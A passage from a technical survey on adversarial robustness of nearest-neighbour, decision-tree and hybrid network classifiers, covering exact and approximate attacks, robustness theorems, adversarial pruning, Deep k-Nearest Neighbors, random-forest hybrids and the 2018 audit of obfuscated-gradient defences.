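| 3 | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 2.967 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | 3.247 (44 hours) | 3.976 (1 minute) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

At k = 1 the region-based figure is also the exact distance, and the new attack's figure is 11 per cent higher. At k = 3 and k = 5 the new attack found closer adversarial examples than the region-based one and took less than 1 per cent as long.

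The choice of attack also changed which classifier looked more robust. On all ten digits with k = 5, the old attack found an average distance of 3.32 for nearest neighbours and failed on 3 per cent of the images. An established gradient-based attack found 2.83 for an adversarially trained network, so nearest neighbours seemed more robust. The new attack succeeded against nearest neighbours on every image, and its average distance of 2.19 was below the adversarially trained network's. An ordinary network was still easier to fool, at 1.40.

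### Does a larger k make the classifier more robust?

Every attack in the last table found larger distances as k grew. Extra neighbours may make the classifier more robust, or they may make adversarial examples harder for the attacks to find. The second explanation accounts for at least part of the rise. The region-based distance rose by 0.77 from k = 1 to k = 5, and the new attack removed 0.16 of that increase.

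Wang and colleagues bound robustness from below with a certificate and from above with an attack. On the digits 0 and 8, the certificate for k = 1 averaged 2.268 and the attack's distance 2.494. For k = 9, the certificate fell slightly to 2.183, while the attack's distance rose to 3.786. Wang and colleagues describe such bounds as tight, which is fair for k = 1, but the bounds for k = 9 are too far apart to show whether nine neighbours are more robust than one.

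Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, search the Voronoi regions in order of distance from the input. Suppose k = 3, with "cats" stored at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, "dogs" at 0.5 and 0.6, and an input at 0.2. Its three nearest neighbours are all cats. When the input moves past 0.3, the dog at 0.5 replaces the cat at 0.1, but cats still win by two to one. Past 0.4, the dog at 0.6 replaces the cat at 0.2 and the label changes, so the minimum distance to a label change is 0.2.

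With more features, each region has many neighbours. The algorithm keeps a list of the region sides it has found, crosses the nearest one next and stops when it enters a region with another label. Because it has already crossed every nearer side, the distance to the last side it crossed is the minimum distance to another label. If it runs out of time first, the distance to the last side it crossed is a lower bound on that minimum. In the example, stopping after the first side would prove that the minimum is at least 0.1.

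The exact search is too slow for large data sets with many features, so Sitawarin and colleagues consider only a limited number of replacement neighbours. This search may miss a closer region, so its result is again only an upper bound. For k = 3, 5 and 7, it still found smaller distances than all the other attacks in the vast majority of tests, by up to 25 per cent on average. The gain was largest where the classes overlapped, with distances as small as a fifth of those from other attacks, so earlier evaluations had overstated robustness most in those cases.

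### When nearest neighbours are provably robust

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, found that how robustness changes as the number of stored examples grows depends on k and on whether an input's class is certain. With two classes, let p(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to the first.

Their first theorem keeps k fixed and assumes that the inputs are spread smoothly enough to have a density, that p is continuous near x, and that p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the minimum adversarial distance at x shrinks to zero as the number of training examples grows.

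The proof relies on clusters that occur by chance. If p(x) is 0.9 around an input and k = 3, three neighbouring examples all belong to the second class with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With enough data, even a tiny area around the input contains 5,000 separate groups of three, and the chance that all three examples in at least one group belong to the second class is over 99 per cent. An attacker who moves the input to the middle of that group changes its predicted label.

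Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this loss of robustness. If p(x) is 0.9 everywhere, the accuracy of 1-nearest neighbour approaches 82 per cent while its robustness falls to zero.

The theorem doesn't apply where the class is certain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that nearest neighbours are robust in such regions, away from the edge of the class, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report a similar result for k = 1 in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019). This may be why the classifier does fairly well on digits, whose class is rarely ambiguous. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 1-nearest neighbour had an accuracy of 95 per cent and an exact distance of 0.137 on the breast-cancer data, but only 69.5 per cent and 0.035 on the diabetes data, where the classes overlap more.

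The second theorem lets k grow with the data. It compares nearest neighbours with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each input its most probable class and so has the highest possible accuracy. If k is at least of the order of

√(d · n · log n),

where d is the number of features and n the number of stored examples, nearest neighbours become robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is. A vote among so many neighbours closely reflects the true probabilities everywhere at once, and chance clusters no longer decide any label. The full condition also divides by a margin, Δ, which is how far the majority class's probability must stay above one half throughout the area around the input. For the result to approach the Bayes-optimal classifier, Δ must shrink towards zero, so k has to be larger still.

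This is the strongest theoretical case for real resistance, but in high dimension it requires a very large k. If the constants and the margin are left out, 13,007 images of 1s and 7s with 784 pixels each would need a k of about 9,800, or three quarters of the stored images. Compressing the images to 25 features reduces k to about 1,750. Bringing k down to 1 per cent of the stored examples at 784 pixels would take roughly 150 million images. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri accept that such values are too high to use in practice, and leave open whether k has to grow this fast. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a digit classifier with k = 5.

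### Adversarial pruning

Removing chance clusters from the training data also makes a small k safer. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proposed a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that keeps the training examples whose labels clearly agree with their surroundings and drops as few others as possible. Yang and colleagues use a simpler rule called adversarial pruning. For a chosen robustness radius r, they keep the largest set of training examples in which any two from different classes are at least 2r apart.

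The factor of 2 follows from the two-example formula. If the input x is a stored example a, its distance to the boundary is ‖z − a‖ / 2, so keeping z at least 2r from a keeps the boundary at least r from a. For an input at distance t from its nearest stored example, the guaranteed distance to the boundary is only r − t, so pruning guarantees little for inputs unlike the training data.

Suppose "cats" are stored at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30, "dogs" at 0.80 and 0.90, and a stray "dog" at 0.20. An input at 0.12 is labelled "cat", but the boundary with the stray dog is at 0.15, only 0.03 away. With r = 0.1, the stray dog is too close to all three cats, and removing it is the smallest change that separates the classes. The nearest boundary is then at 0.55, which is 0.43 from the input.

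With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set of examples to remove. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

The table shows the effect on 1-nearest neighbour with r = 0.3, using exact ℓ∞ distances.

| Data | Distance before and after | Accuracy before and after, per cent | Examples kept |
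|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 v 7 | 0.070 and 0.097 | 97.5 and 96.5 | 11,128 of 13,007 |
| Breast cancer | 0.137 and 0.193 | 95.0 and 95.0 | 473 of 483 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 and 0.164 | 69.5 and 66.0 | 379 of 568 |
| Half-moons | 0.058 and 0.161 | 92.0 and 84.0 | 1,144 of 2,000 |
| Fourclass (two features) | 0.090 and 0.278 | 100 and 75.0 | 453 of 662 |

These gains can't be due to gradient masking, because the distances are exact. But some came with a large loss of accuracy, and a useless classifier can score well on distance alone. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples, and with r = 0.5, 3-nearest neighbours did this on the diabetes data.

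Adversarial training had the opposite effect on 1-nearest neighbour, reducing its distances on eight of the nine data sets. This is probably because each added example sits close to the other class, which brings the boundary closer to that class's examples.

Yang and colleagues present pruning as an approximation to what they call the r-optimal classifier, which maximises the probability that an input is both correctly labelled and at least a distance r from the decision boundary. When r = 0, this is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which maximises accuracy.

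The Bayes-optimal and r-optimal classifiers can differ a lot. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all belong to class A except those between 0.49 and 0.51, which belong to B. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels every input correctly, but with r = 0.05 it is robust on only 88 per cent of them, because every input from 0.44 to 0.56 is within r of a boundary. The r-optimal classifier labels every input A, so it is both correct and robust on 98 per cent.

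That is an improvement only if the budget makes sense. Here, moving an input from 0.47 to 0.50 changes its true class, so a classifier that still returns A is wrong. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* raises the same problem, since an attacker with a large enough budget can use real examples of another class. It therefore confines the attacker to the original example's Voronoi cell as well as to the budget. Under that rule, 1-nearest neighbour is by definition as robust as possible on its training data, because its prediction never changes inside a cell.

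### What explains the resistance to transfer

In 2016, the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted adversarial examples made on other models even though the changes to the images were large. Their average ℓ1 size was 11.5 per cent, or an ℓ2 distance of roughly 4.7 if each altered pixel changed by the full 0.25. Wang and colleagues later computed the exact distance needed to fool the same kind of classifier and found an average of 1.49, about a third as large. The changes were therefore large enough to fool the classifier on many images, and most of the failed attacks probably failed because they changed the images in the wrong direction.

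If the boundary were one flat surface at a distance of 1.49, a change of length 4.7 would cross it only if it pointed within about 72 degrees of the shortest route. With 784 pixels, a random direction is nearly always close to 90 degrees from that route, and a change of the same length would bring the image only about 0.17 closer to the boundary. An attack made on another model therefore has to move the image much further towards the boundary than a random change would.

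An attack designed for another model can fail against a nearest-neighbour classifier because of the shape of the Voronoi cells. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that when stored examples densely cover a surface, their cells are long in the directions that leave the surface. For example, if all the cats and dogs are stored along a horizontal line, every cell is a vertical strip, and moving an input up or down never changes its nearest neighbour. Another model may have learned to respond to vertical changes because no training example discouraged it. An attack on that model would then move the input vertically, which would not change the nearest-neighbour prediction.

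Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's transfer tests fit this explanation. Attacks built against a neural network were less effective on nearest neighbours than attacks built against a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier, which has a similar structure. Attacks by an attacker who knew the stored examples were more effective than either.

The resistance to transfer was therefore real, but it was mostly resistance to perturbations in directions chosen for other models. Papernot, Jha and colleagues had used nearest neighbours as their example of gradient masking. The exact measurements support that description for about a quarter of the digits at a budget of 0.1, and for at least as many correctly labelled digits at the budget of 0.25 used in the 2016 experiments. At 0.1, nearly three quarters of the digits had no adversarial example.

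## Nearest-neighbour and random-forest stages added to neural networks

Nearest neighbours and trees can classify handwritten digits from raw pixels, but they do poorly on photographs. Neural networks do better because each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, called features, which are more useful for telling classes apart. Researchers have therefore built designs in which a network computes the features and a nearest-neighbour search or a random forest chooses the label from them. Two groups proposed such designs as defences against adversarial examples in 2018 and 2019. In both designs, the last stage has no usable gradient, but the network before it does.

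### The gradient before the last stage

The combined classifier is g(φ(x)), where φ is the feature extractor, the part of the network that computes the features, and g is the final nearest-neighbour or random-forest stage. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to x is the derivative of g times the derivative of φ. Since g is flat almost everywhere, this product is zero, and FGSM and PGD leave the input unchanged.

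An attacker can simply leave g out of the calculation. They pick the features h* of some training image from another class and use gradient descent to find a small change δ that minimises

‖φ(x + δ) − h*‖².

This needs only the derivative of φ. The last stage takes only the features as input, so it will usually return the other label once they are close enough to h*.

Suppose the network computes one feature, h = 2x₁ − x₂, and a tree labels the input "low" if h is at or below 0.50 and "high" otherwise. The input (0.60, 0.50) has h = 0.70, so its label is "high". The label's gradient is zero, but the gradient of h is (2, −1). An attacker who knows a "low" training example with h = 0.20 can move h towards that value by lowering x₁ and raising x₂. Changing each coordinate by 0.10 reduces h to 0.40, and the tree returns "low". The attacker doesn't need to know the tree's threshold, but with it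 they could work out that a change of 0.067 is enough.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) take a trained network and change only how it makes predictions. They run every training image through the network and store each layer's output. For a new image, they find the 75 training images with the most similar outputs at each layer and collect their labels. They reason that an adversarial example usually resembles its true class in the early layers and drifts towards the wrong class in the later ones, so its neighbours' labels will conflict.

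To measure the conflict, they count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from a candidate label j. This count is called the nonconformity α(x, j). They then compare it with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that the network did not train on:

p_j(x) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j).

The classifier returns the label with the largest p_j, and that value is the prediction's credibility. This way of turning counts into a score comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics.

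For example, four layers with 75 neighbours each give 300 labels. If 290 are "6" and 10 are "5", the nonconformity of "6" is 10. If 450 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the answer is "6" with a credibility of 0.60. An attacker then alters the image so that 190 labels are "5" and 110 are "6". The answer changes to "5", but if only 15 calibration images have a nonconformity of 110 or more, its credibility is 0.02, so a system that rejects answers with low credibility would catch it.

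Papernot and McDaniel tested FGSM, the basic iterative method and the Carlini–Wagner attack on digits, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools a network. Papernot and McDaniel made the adversarial examples on the ordinary network, so these were transfer attacks on the new classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the network alone and then for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

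| Data and budget | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.25 | 27.1 and 54.9 | 0.7 and 16.8 | 0.7 and 94.4 |
| House numbers, 0.05 | 9.3 and 28.6 | 4.7 and 17.9 | 4.7 and 80.5 |
| Traffic signs, 0.1 | 12.3 and 22.3 | 6.5 and 13.6 | 3.0 and 74.5 |

The budgets apply only to the first two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner examples lie just past the network's boundary, so many fail to transfer, as with the one-split tree and its substitute.

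Papernot and McDaniel claim that their method's wrong answers on adversarial examples mostly come with low credibility, and that an attacker who knows about the defence often has to change what the image shows. They acknowledge that the error rate remains high. To test the second claim, they wrote an attack through the feature extractor. It finds the training image of another class whose first-layer output is closest to that of the input, then changes the input so that its own first-layer output matches. This succeeded on 19.6 per cent of digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and on 70.0 per cent of house numbers at 0.1. They show a grid of successful images and argue that these had become ambiguous or had turned into the other digit. This is a reasonable defence of the 70 per cent figure, but it relies on judging the images by eye.

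### Replacing the neighbour count

The attack by Papernot and McDaniel tried to make an altered image match one particular training image, which is more than an attack needs to do. The altered image wins the vote if enough of its neighbours come from the other class. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked the vote directly.

At each layer, a stored image gets a vote if its distance from the input is at most η, the distance to the 75th neighbour. This is a yes-or-no rule, so moving a stored image from 0.50 beyond the threshold to 0.40 beyond it changes nothing. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the rule with a gradual function of the distance,

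σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4u)),

where u is how far the stored image lies beyond the threshold. The same move now lowers σ from 0.88 to 0.83, and the attacker can tell that it helped. The attack takes 75 training images of one other class, adds up their σ values over all the layers, and uses gradient descent to make the sum as small as possible. The gradient passes through the distances into the network and back to the pixels. To save time, η stays fixed at an average value for each layer.

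They rebuilt the defence for MNIST with the original settings. In the table, "one image" is Papernot and McDaniel's attack and "gradual vote" is the new one. The attacks' sizes and credibilities are averages over the successful adversarial examples.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy, per cent | ℓ2 size | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.83 | 0 | 0.664 |
| One image | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 88.91 | 2.66 | 0.081 |
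| Gradual vote | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 17.44 | 3.48 | 0.104 |
| One image | ℓ2 about 3.48 | 50.04 | 3.44 | 0.139 |
| Gradual vote | ℓ2 about 3.48 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 0.376 |
| Gradual vote | ℓ2, penalised but not capped | 0.00 | 2.16 | 0.048 |

Accuracy fell to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so the earlier attack's failure on four out of five digits at that budget was due to a weakness in the attack.

The results also undercut Papernot and McDaniel's reason for expecting visible changes, that an attacker has to alter the first layer's output. In one of Sitawarin and Wagner's examples, most of the altered image's first-layer neighbours still belong to the correct class, and the attack succeeds through the later layers. Some of their ℓ2 changes alter the digit, for instance by fading the stroke that separates a 6 from a 5. The ℓ∞ changes usually spread over the whole image and leave the digit readable.

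### How much the credibility score helps

Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 would catch most of the adversarial examples made at ℓ∞ 0.2 and 0.3, but 28 per cent of those made at 0.2 and 43 per cent of those made at 0.3 would still get through. Accuracy on unaltered digits would drop from 98.83 to 91.15 per cent.

This loss of accuracy follows from the definition of the score. An image's credibility is its rank among ordinary images from the same source, and up to about a tenth of ordinary images must fall in the lowest tenth of that ranking. A threshold of 0.1 can therefore reject nearly 10 per cent of legitimate inputs, however good the network is.

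The attack didn't try to raise credibility, and an attacker who does must change the image more. In their 2020 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner used their improved attack with guide examples and kept an adversarial example only if nearly all its neighbours came from the wrong class. Requiring a credibility of at least 0.275 raised the average ℓ2 change from 1.75 to 3.39. Requiring a credibility of 1 raised it to 4.03, and the changes were plainly visible. They conclude that the score may be a good filter for ℓ2 attacks on digits, though a better attack could overturn this. This result is the best evidence in the defence's favour, but a threshold of 0.275 could reject up to about 27 per cent of legitimate images.

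Without the filter, the nearest-neighbour stage adds little. The same paper gives average ℓ2 distances for several combinations on MNIST.

| Last stage | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own output | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Neighbours at every layer | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours at the last hidden layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Neighbours in compressed features from several layers | 1.26 | 2.40 |

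All these figures are upper bounds, and the first row comes from a different attack. Still, adversarial training increased the distance far more than any of the nearest-neighbour stages did, and adding any of the three stages to the adversarially trained network did not increase it further. All three designs with an ordinary network were easier to fool than nearest neighbours on raw pixels, which had a distance of 2.19. The network raised accuracy from about 97 to 99 per cent, but it probably also made the classifier easier to attack by supplying a gradient that raw pixels do not have.

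Later attacks lowered the estimates again on harder images. *AdvKnn* (2019) trains a small network to imitate the distribution of the nearest neighbours and uses its gradients. In *ASK* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues use a smooth comparison between the input's similarity to its own class and its similarity to the others. They tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an adversarially trained network and a budget of 8 out of 255 colour levels. With neighbours taken from one late layer, accuracy was 50.5 per cent under *AdvKnn*, 50.8 under another earlier attack and 36.7 under the new one. PGD on the network's own output left about 31.7 per cent. The nearest-neighbour stage therefore accounts for at most 5 points of the remaining accuracy, and a stronger attack might remove those too.

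### A random forest in place of the last layers

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, train a network, then replace its last few layers with a random forest trained on the output of the remaining layers. They say this differs from hiding gradients because a forest has no gradient, and that the model can "successfully and completely defend the white-box attacks".

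To decide where to cut the network, they compared each layer's outputs for ordinary images and for adversarial examples made by the Carlini–Wagner attack. In VGG-16, a standard image network, the relative difference grew from 0.01 after the first layer to 0.65 after the last one measured. They placed the forest just before the layer where the difference jumped most, while also taking accuracy into account. The forest lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 0.7 and 2.9 points.

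The next table gives their main results for the original network and then for the hybrid. AlexNet and VGG-16 classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and a smaller network classified digits.

| Test | AlexNet | VGG-16 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner on the model itself, success in per cent | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner on the original network, success on the hybrid | 4.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
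| ZOO, success in per cent | 89.7 and 5.4 | 86.8 and 3.6 | 98.9 and 0.9 |
| Attack through a substitute, success in per cent | 47.2 and 44.9 | 70.3 and 69.7 | 45.7 and 43.1 |
| Boundary Attack, distance reached | 4.58 and 5.87 | 5.66 and 5.74 | 16.6 and 11.1 |

The zeros in the first row don't measure robustness, because gradients cannot pass back through the forest, as Ding and colleagues explain. ZOO has a similar problem because it estimates gradients from changes in the model's scores, and small changes to the input usually leave a tree's scores unchanged.

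The advantage nearly disappears in the last two rows, where the attacks need no gradient from the target. On photographs with a budget of 0.1, an attack using a substitute model fooled the VGG-16 hybrid on 69.7 per cent of images, almost as often as the plain network. At the more usual budget of 0.03, the rates were also about equal, at 12.5 and 13.1 per cent. A white-box attacker can also train a substitute, so the paper's own figures contradict the claim of a complete defence, at least at the larger budget.

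The Boundary Attack ran for only 100 steps, with half the usual number of trial moves in each, but it still found adversarial examples closer to the original digits on the hybrid than on the plain network.

### Why the transfer rates were low

The second row looks like the strongest evidence for the hybrid. Ding and colleagues call this test "ultra white-box" because the attacker has the original network as well as the hybrid. The attacker took gradients through the whole original network, including the layers the forest had replaced, and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the hybrid.

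Two choices kept the success rates down. First, the adversarial examples again lay just past the original network's boundary. Papernot and McDaniel's digit classifier had kept 94.4 per cent accuracy on examples of that kind, but only 16.8 per cent against the basic iterative method. Second, the test counted an attack as a success only if the hybrid returned the specific wrong label the attacker had chosen. If the attacker wanted a cat to be labelled a dog and the hybrid labelled it a horse, the attack had failed. The hybrid's accuracy on these images could therefore be much lower than the table suggests.

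When Ding and colleagues moved the forest to a late layer, the transfer rate rose from 4.8 to 36.9 per cent on AlexNet and from 5.6 to 57.3 per cent on VGG-16. The rates were lower at the earlier layer probably because the Carlini–Wagner attack aimed to change the network's final output and disturbed the earlier features only slightly, so the forest's input hardly changed. The missing gradient cannot explain the difference, because a forest is equally non-differentiable at either layer.

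An attacker who knows where the forest sits would aim at those earlier features instead. Papernot and McDaniel had run such an attack on a first layer in 2018, but Ding and colleagues did not try one. They also didn't attack a smoothed version of the forest joined to the real feature extractor, or run a label-only attack for long enough to get close to the boundary. They set aside Kantchelian and colleagues' work on tree ensembles because it "handles regression trees while we use classification trees". That is a weak reason, since Kantchelian and colleagues had computed exact distances for a random forest too.

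No independent group appears to have re-tested the hybrid, so its resistance to an attack through its feature extractor is untested. The closest thing to an evaluation is a remark by Cohen and Giryes (2021) in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*. They write that Ding and colleagues do not show robustness to white-box attacks, and that an attacker could estimate the masked gradients by replacing the forest with a differentiable substitute, a technique from a 2018 audit of defences.

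Cohen and Giryes tested a related defence of their own, which makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs them all through a network, and uses a random forest to choose the label from the network's outputs. To attack it, they trained a six-layer network to imitate the forest, joined it to the real feature extractor, made adversarial examples on that combination and tried them on the original defence. In the supplement to a later version of the paper, Cohen and Giryes (2024) accept that this attack can get around the defence when the network has had only ordinary training, but add that the changes are visible to the naked eye.

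Another of their attacks ignored the forest and ran PGD using the network's gradients, averaged over the altered copies. They reported that this greatly weakened the defence. The forest itself had contributed little, since replacing it with a simple vote among the copies reduced accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points against ten attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

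## The 2018 audit of nine defences and the signs of gradient masking

Cohen and Giryes attacked their own defence by replacing its random forest with a differentiable imitation. That technique comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an audit of nine neural-network defences that the International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted that year. All nine papers argued for robustness against a white-box attacker but offered no proof. Seven defences relied on gradients that an attacker could not use. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly, under the conditions each paper had set.

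### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. They distinguish it from misleading gradients that a network learns during training, and they describe three causes.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step with no derivative, such as rounding, or because the arithmetic is unstable. Decision trees also have shattered gradients, although they were not designed as a defence.

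Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices at test time, such as how to resize each image. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many choices, a method called expectation over transformation. The paper introducing one resizing defence had called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

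Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so a hundred steps with a derivative of 0.5 each give a gradient of about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred with 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷. Defences that rebuild an image in many small steps before classifying it have this problem. An attacker can avoid it by searching over a different set of variables, or by approximating the derivative of the whole rebuilding process.

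| Defence | Gradients | Data | Accuracy under the audit's attack, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0 |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Random pruning of the network | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0 |
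| PixelDefend (rebuilds the image) | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN (rebuilds the image) | vanishing or exploding | digits | 55 |
| Adversarial training | usable | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | usable | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The CIFAR-10 figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 of 255 colour levels, except the figure for cascade adversarial training, which is for half that budget.

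Athalye and colleagues defeated one defence, Defense-GAN, only partly. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images that the network can produce, and a perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged. The real version only approximates the closest image, and this error made more than half of the attacks fail.

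### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

To attack defences that shatter gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute its output, but uses the derivative of a smooth approximation for the gradient.

Thermometer encoding shows how this works, and it cuts its inputs at thresholds just as a tree does. Before an image reaches the network, the defence turns each colour value x into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.62 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to x almost never changes the row, so the derivative is zero. The stand-in for entry k is

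min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1).

The stand-in's derivative is 1 for every threshold below x and 0 for every threshold above it. Athalye and colleagues write that rounding the stand-in down gives the real entry, but for colour values between 0 and 1 that would produce only zeros. Rounding up gives the right row. This mistake doesn't affect the derivatives that the attack uses.

One step of the attack on the value 0.62 goes as follows.

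1. The attacker encodes the image with the real thresholds and runs the network to get the loss.
2. The attacker computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry. The network is smooth, so these derivatives are real. Suppose they are −0.1 for the fifth entry, −0.3 for the sixth and zero for the rest, which means that the loss would rise if either entry fell.
3. The attacker multiplies each of them by the stand-in's derivative, which is 1 for both entries, and adds up the results to get −0.4.
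4. The sum is negative, so the attacker lowers x by a small step, say 0.01, and starts again.

The first step takes x to 0.61 and leaves the row unchanged. The second takes it to 0.60, which changes the sixth entry to 0 and so changes the real loss. The stand-in keeps pointing towards the threshold even while the real derivative is zero.

The designers' own attack had left accuracy at 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 1 per cent at 0.015 and to zero at 0.031, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and claimed 80 per cent accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent for adversarial training without the encoding. In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples made on a different network had already cut the combined defence's accuracy to 67 per cent. This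 was a warning sign, because their white-box attack should have done at least as well.

The attack works better when it runs the real defence to compute the output and uses a stand-in only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for both, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

With trees, using the real output can remove the gradient again. Suppose a tree returns "low" only if x₁ and x₂ are both at or below 0.5, and the input is (0.60, 0.55). The "low" output is the product of two yes-or-no answers, both 0 for this input. By the product rule, its derivative with respect to x₁ is the slope of the first answer times the value of the second, which is zero whatever stand-in supplies the slope. If the attacker also smooths the values, with a temperature of 0.05, the two answers become 0.12 and 0.27. The derivatives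 are then about −0.57 for x₁ and −0.47 for x₂, so the attacker knows to lower both features. The smoothed ensembles described earlier also provide a usable gradient because they replace the hard splits throughout.

### Five signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack failed because of the gradients. Each would be impossible or very unlikely if the attack worked properly.

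- One-step attacks beat iterated ones. An iterated attack can do everything a single step can and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed on less than 100 per cent of inputs. With no limit, an attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else, so every classifier should fail.
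- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A search with a useful direction should find anything that blind guessing finds.
- Larger budgets do not increase the success rate. Every change permitted under a small budget is also permitted under a larger one.

Black-box attacks worked better than white-box attacks on thermometer encoding and, in the 2016 experiments, on an adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks on their own adversarially trained network, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what Mądry's group had claimed.

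### The signs without a gradient

The five signs compare a working gradient-based attack with a failing one. On a tree, gradient-based attacks always fail, so some of these comparisons give the same result whether or not the input is fragile.

This is easy to check with the one-split tree, whose threshold is 0.50. With a budget of 0.05, the input 0.51 is fragile and 0.90 is robust. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that has stored a "low" example at 0.40 and a "high" one at 0.60 also has its boundary at 0.50, so the table applies to both classifiers. The gradient-based attacks start from the unchanged input.

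| Check | Fragile input, 0.51 | Robust input, 0.90 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step against many | both fail | both fail | short against long runs of a gradient-free search |
| Black-box against white-box | black-box succeeds | both fail | label-only attack against one that reads the thresholds or stored examples |
| Unlimited budget | gradient-based attack fails | gradient-based attack fails | distance found against the exact distance |
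| Random sampling | 40 per cent of points succeed | no point succeeds | random sampling against the best gradient-free attack |
| Larger budget | gradient-based attack still fails | gradient-based attack still fails | the same check with a gradient-free attack |

Three of the checks become uninformative. FGSM and PGD both have a success rate of zero, so comparing them shows no sign of masking even where masking is complete. The checks with unlimited and larger budgets show a sign of masking even at the robust input. The other two checks still distinguish the robust input from the masked one, but only because they use an attack that doesn't need gradients.

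Evaluators can replace the comparison of one-step and many-step attacks by running a gradient-free search for longer and checking whether it keeps finding adversarial examples closer to the original input. The distances kept falling when Cheng and colleagues attacked boosted trees on the HIGGS data. If the distances stop falling, the search may be stuck, and closer examples may exist.

A white-box attack on a tree should use its thresholds, and one on nearest neighbours should use the positions of the stored examples. If a label-only attack finds a closer adversarial example, the white-box attack has failed to find the closest one. This happened with random forests, where the label-only attack did as well as or better than Yang and colleagues' approximate region-based attack on about half of the data sets.

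An evaluator learns little from giving a label-only attack an unlimited perturbation budget, because the attack nearly always returns an adversarial example, however far it is from the original input. It is more useful to compare the distances the attack finds with those from exact search on a few inputs, or with a certificate where exact search is too slow. On the ten digits, exact search showed how much Sign-OPT had overestimated the distances.

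Random sampling needs no gradient, and any adversarial example it finds shows that the model is vulnerable. Failing to find one is weaker evidence of robustness as the number of features grows. If an input must cross 10 thresholds at once and a random point crosses each with a probability of 40 per cent, 100,000 points will include about ten adversarial examples. With 20 thresholds and the same number of points, the chance of finding one is about 0.1 per cent. Random sampling is also weak against nearest neighbours on digits, where a random change barely moves the input towards the boundary.

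A larger budget remains a good check on gradient-free attacks that try to fool the classifier within a fixed limit. It would detect Cube stepping over a narrow region, as in the earlier example. The check is uninformative for an attack that reports the smallest change it found, because raising the budget automatically increases the share of inputs whose smallest change falls below it.

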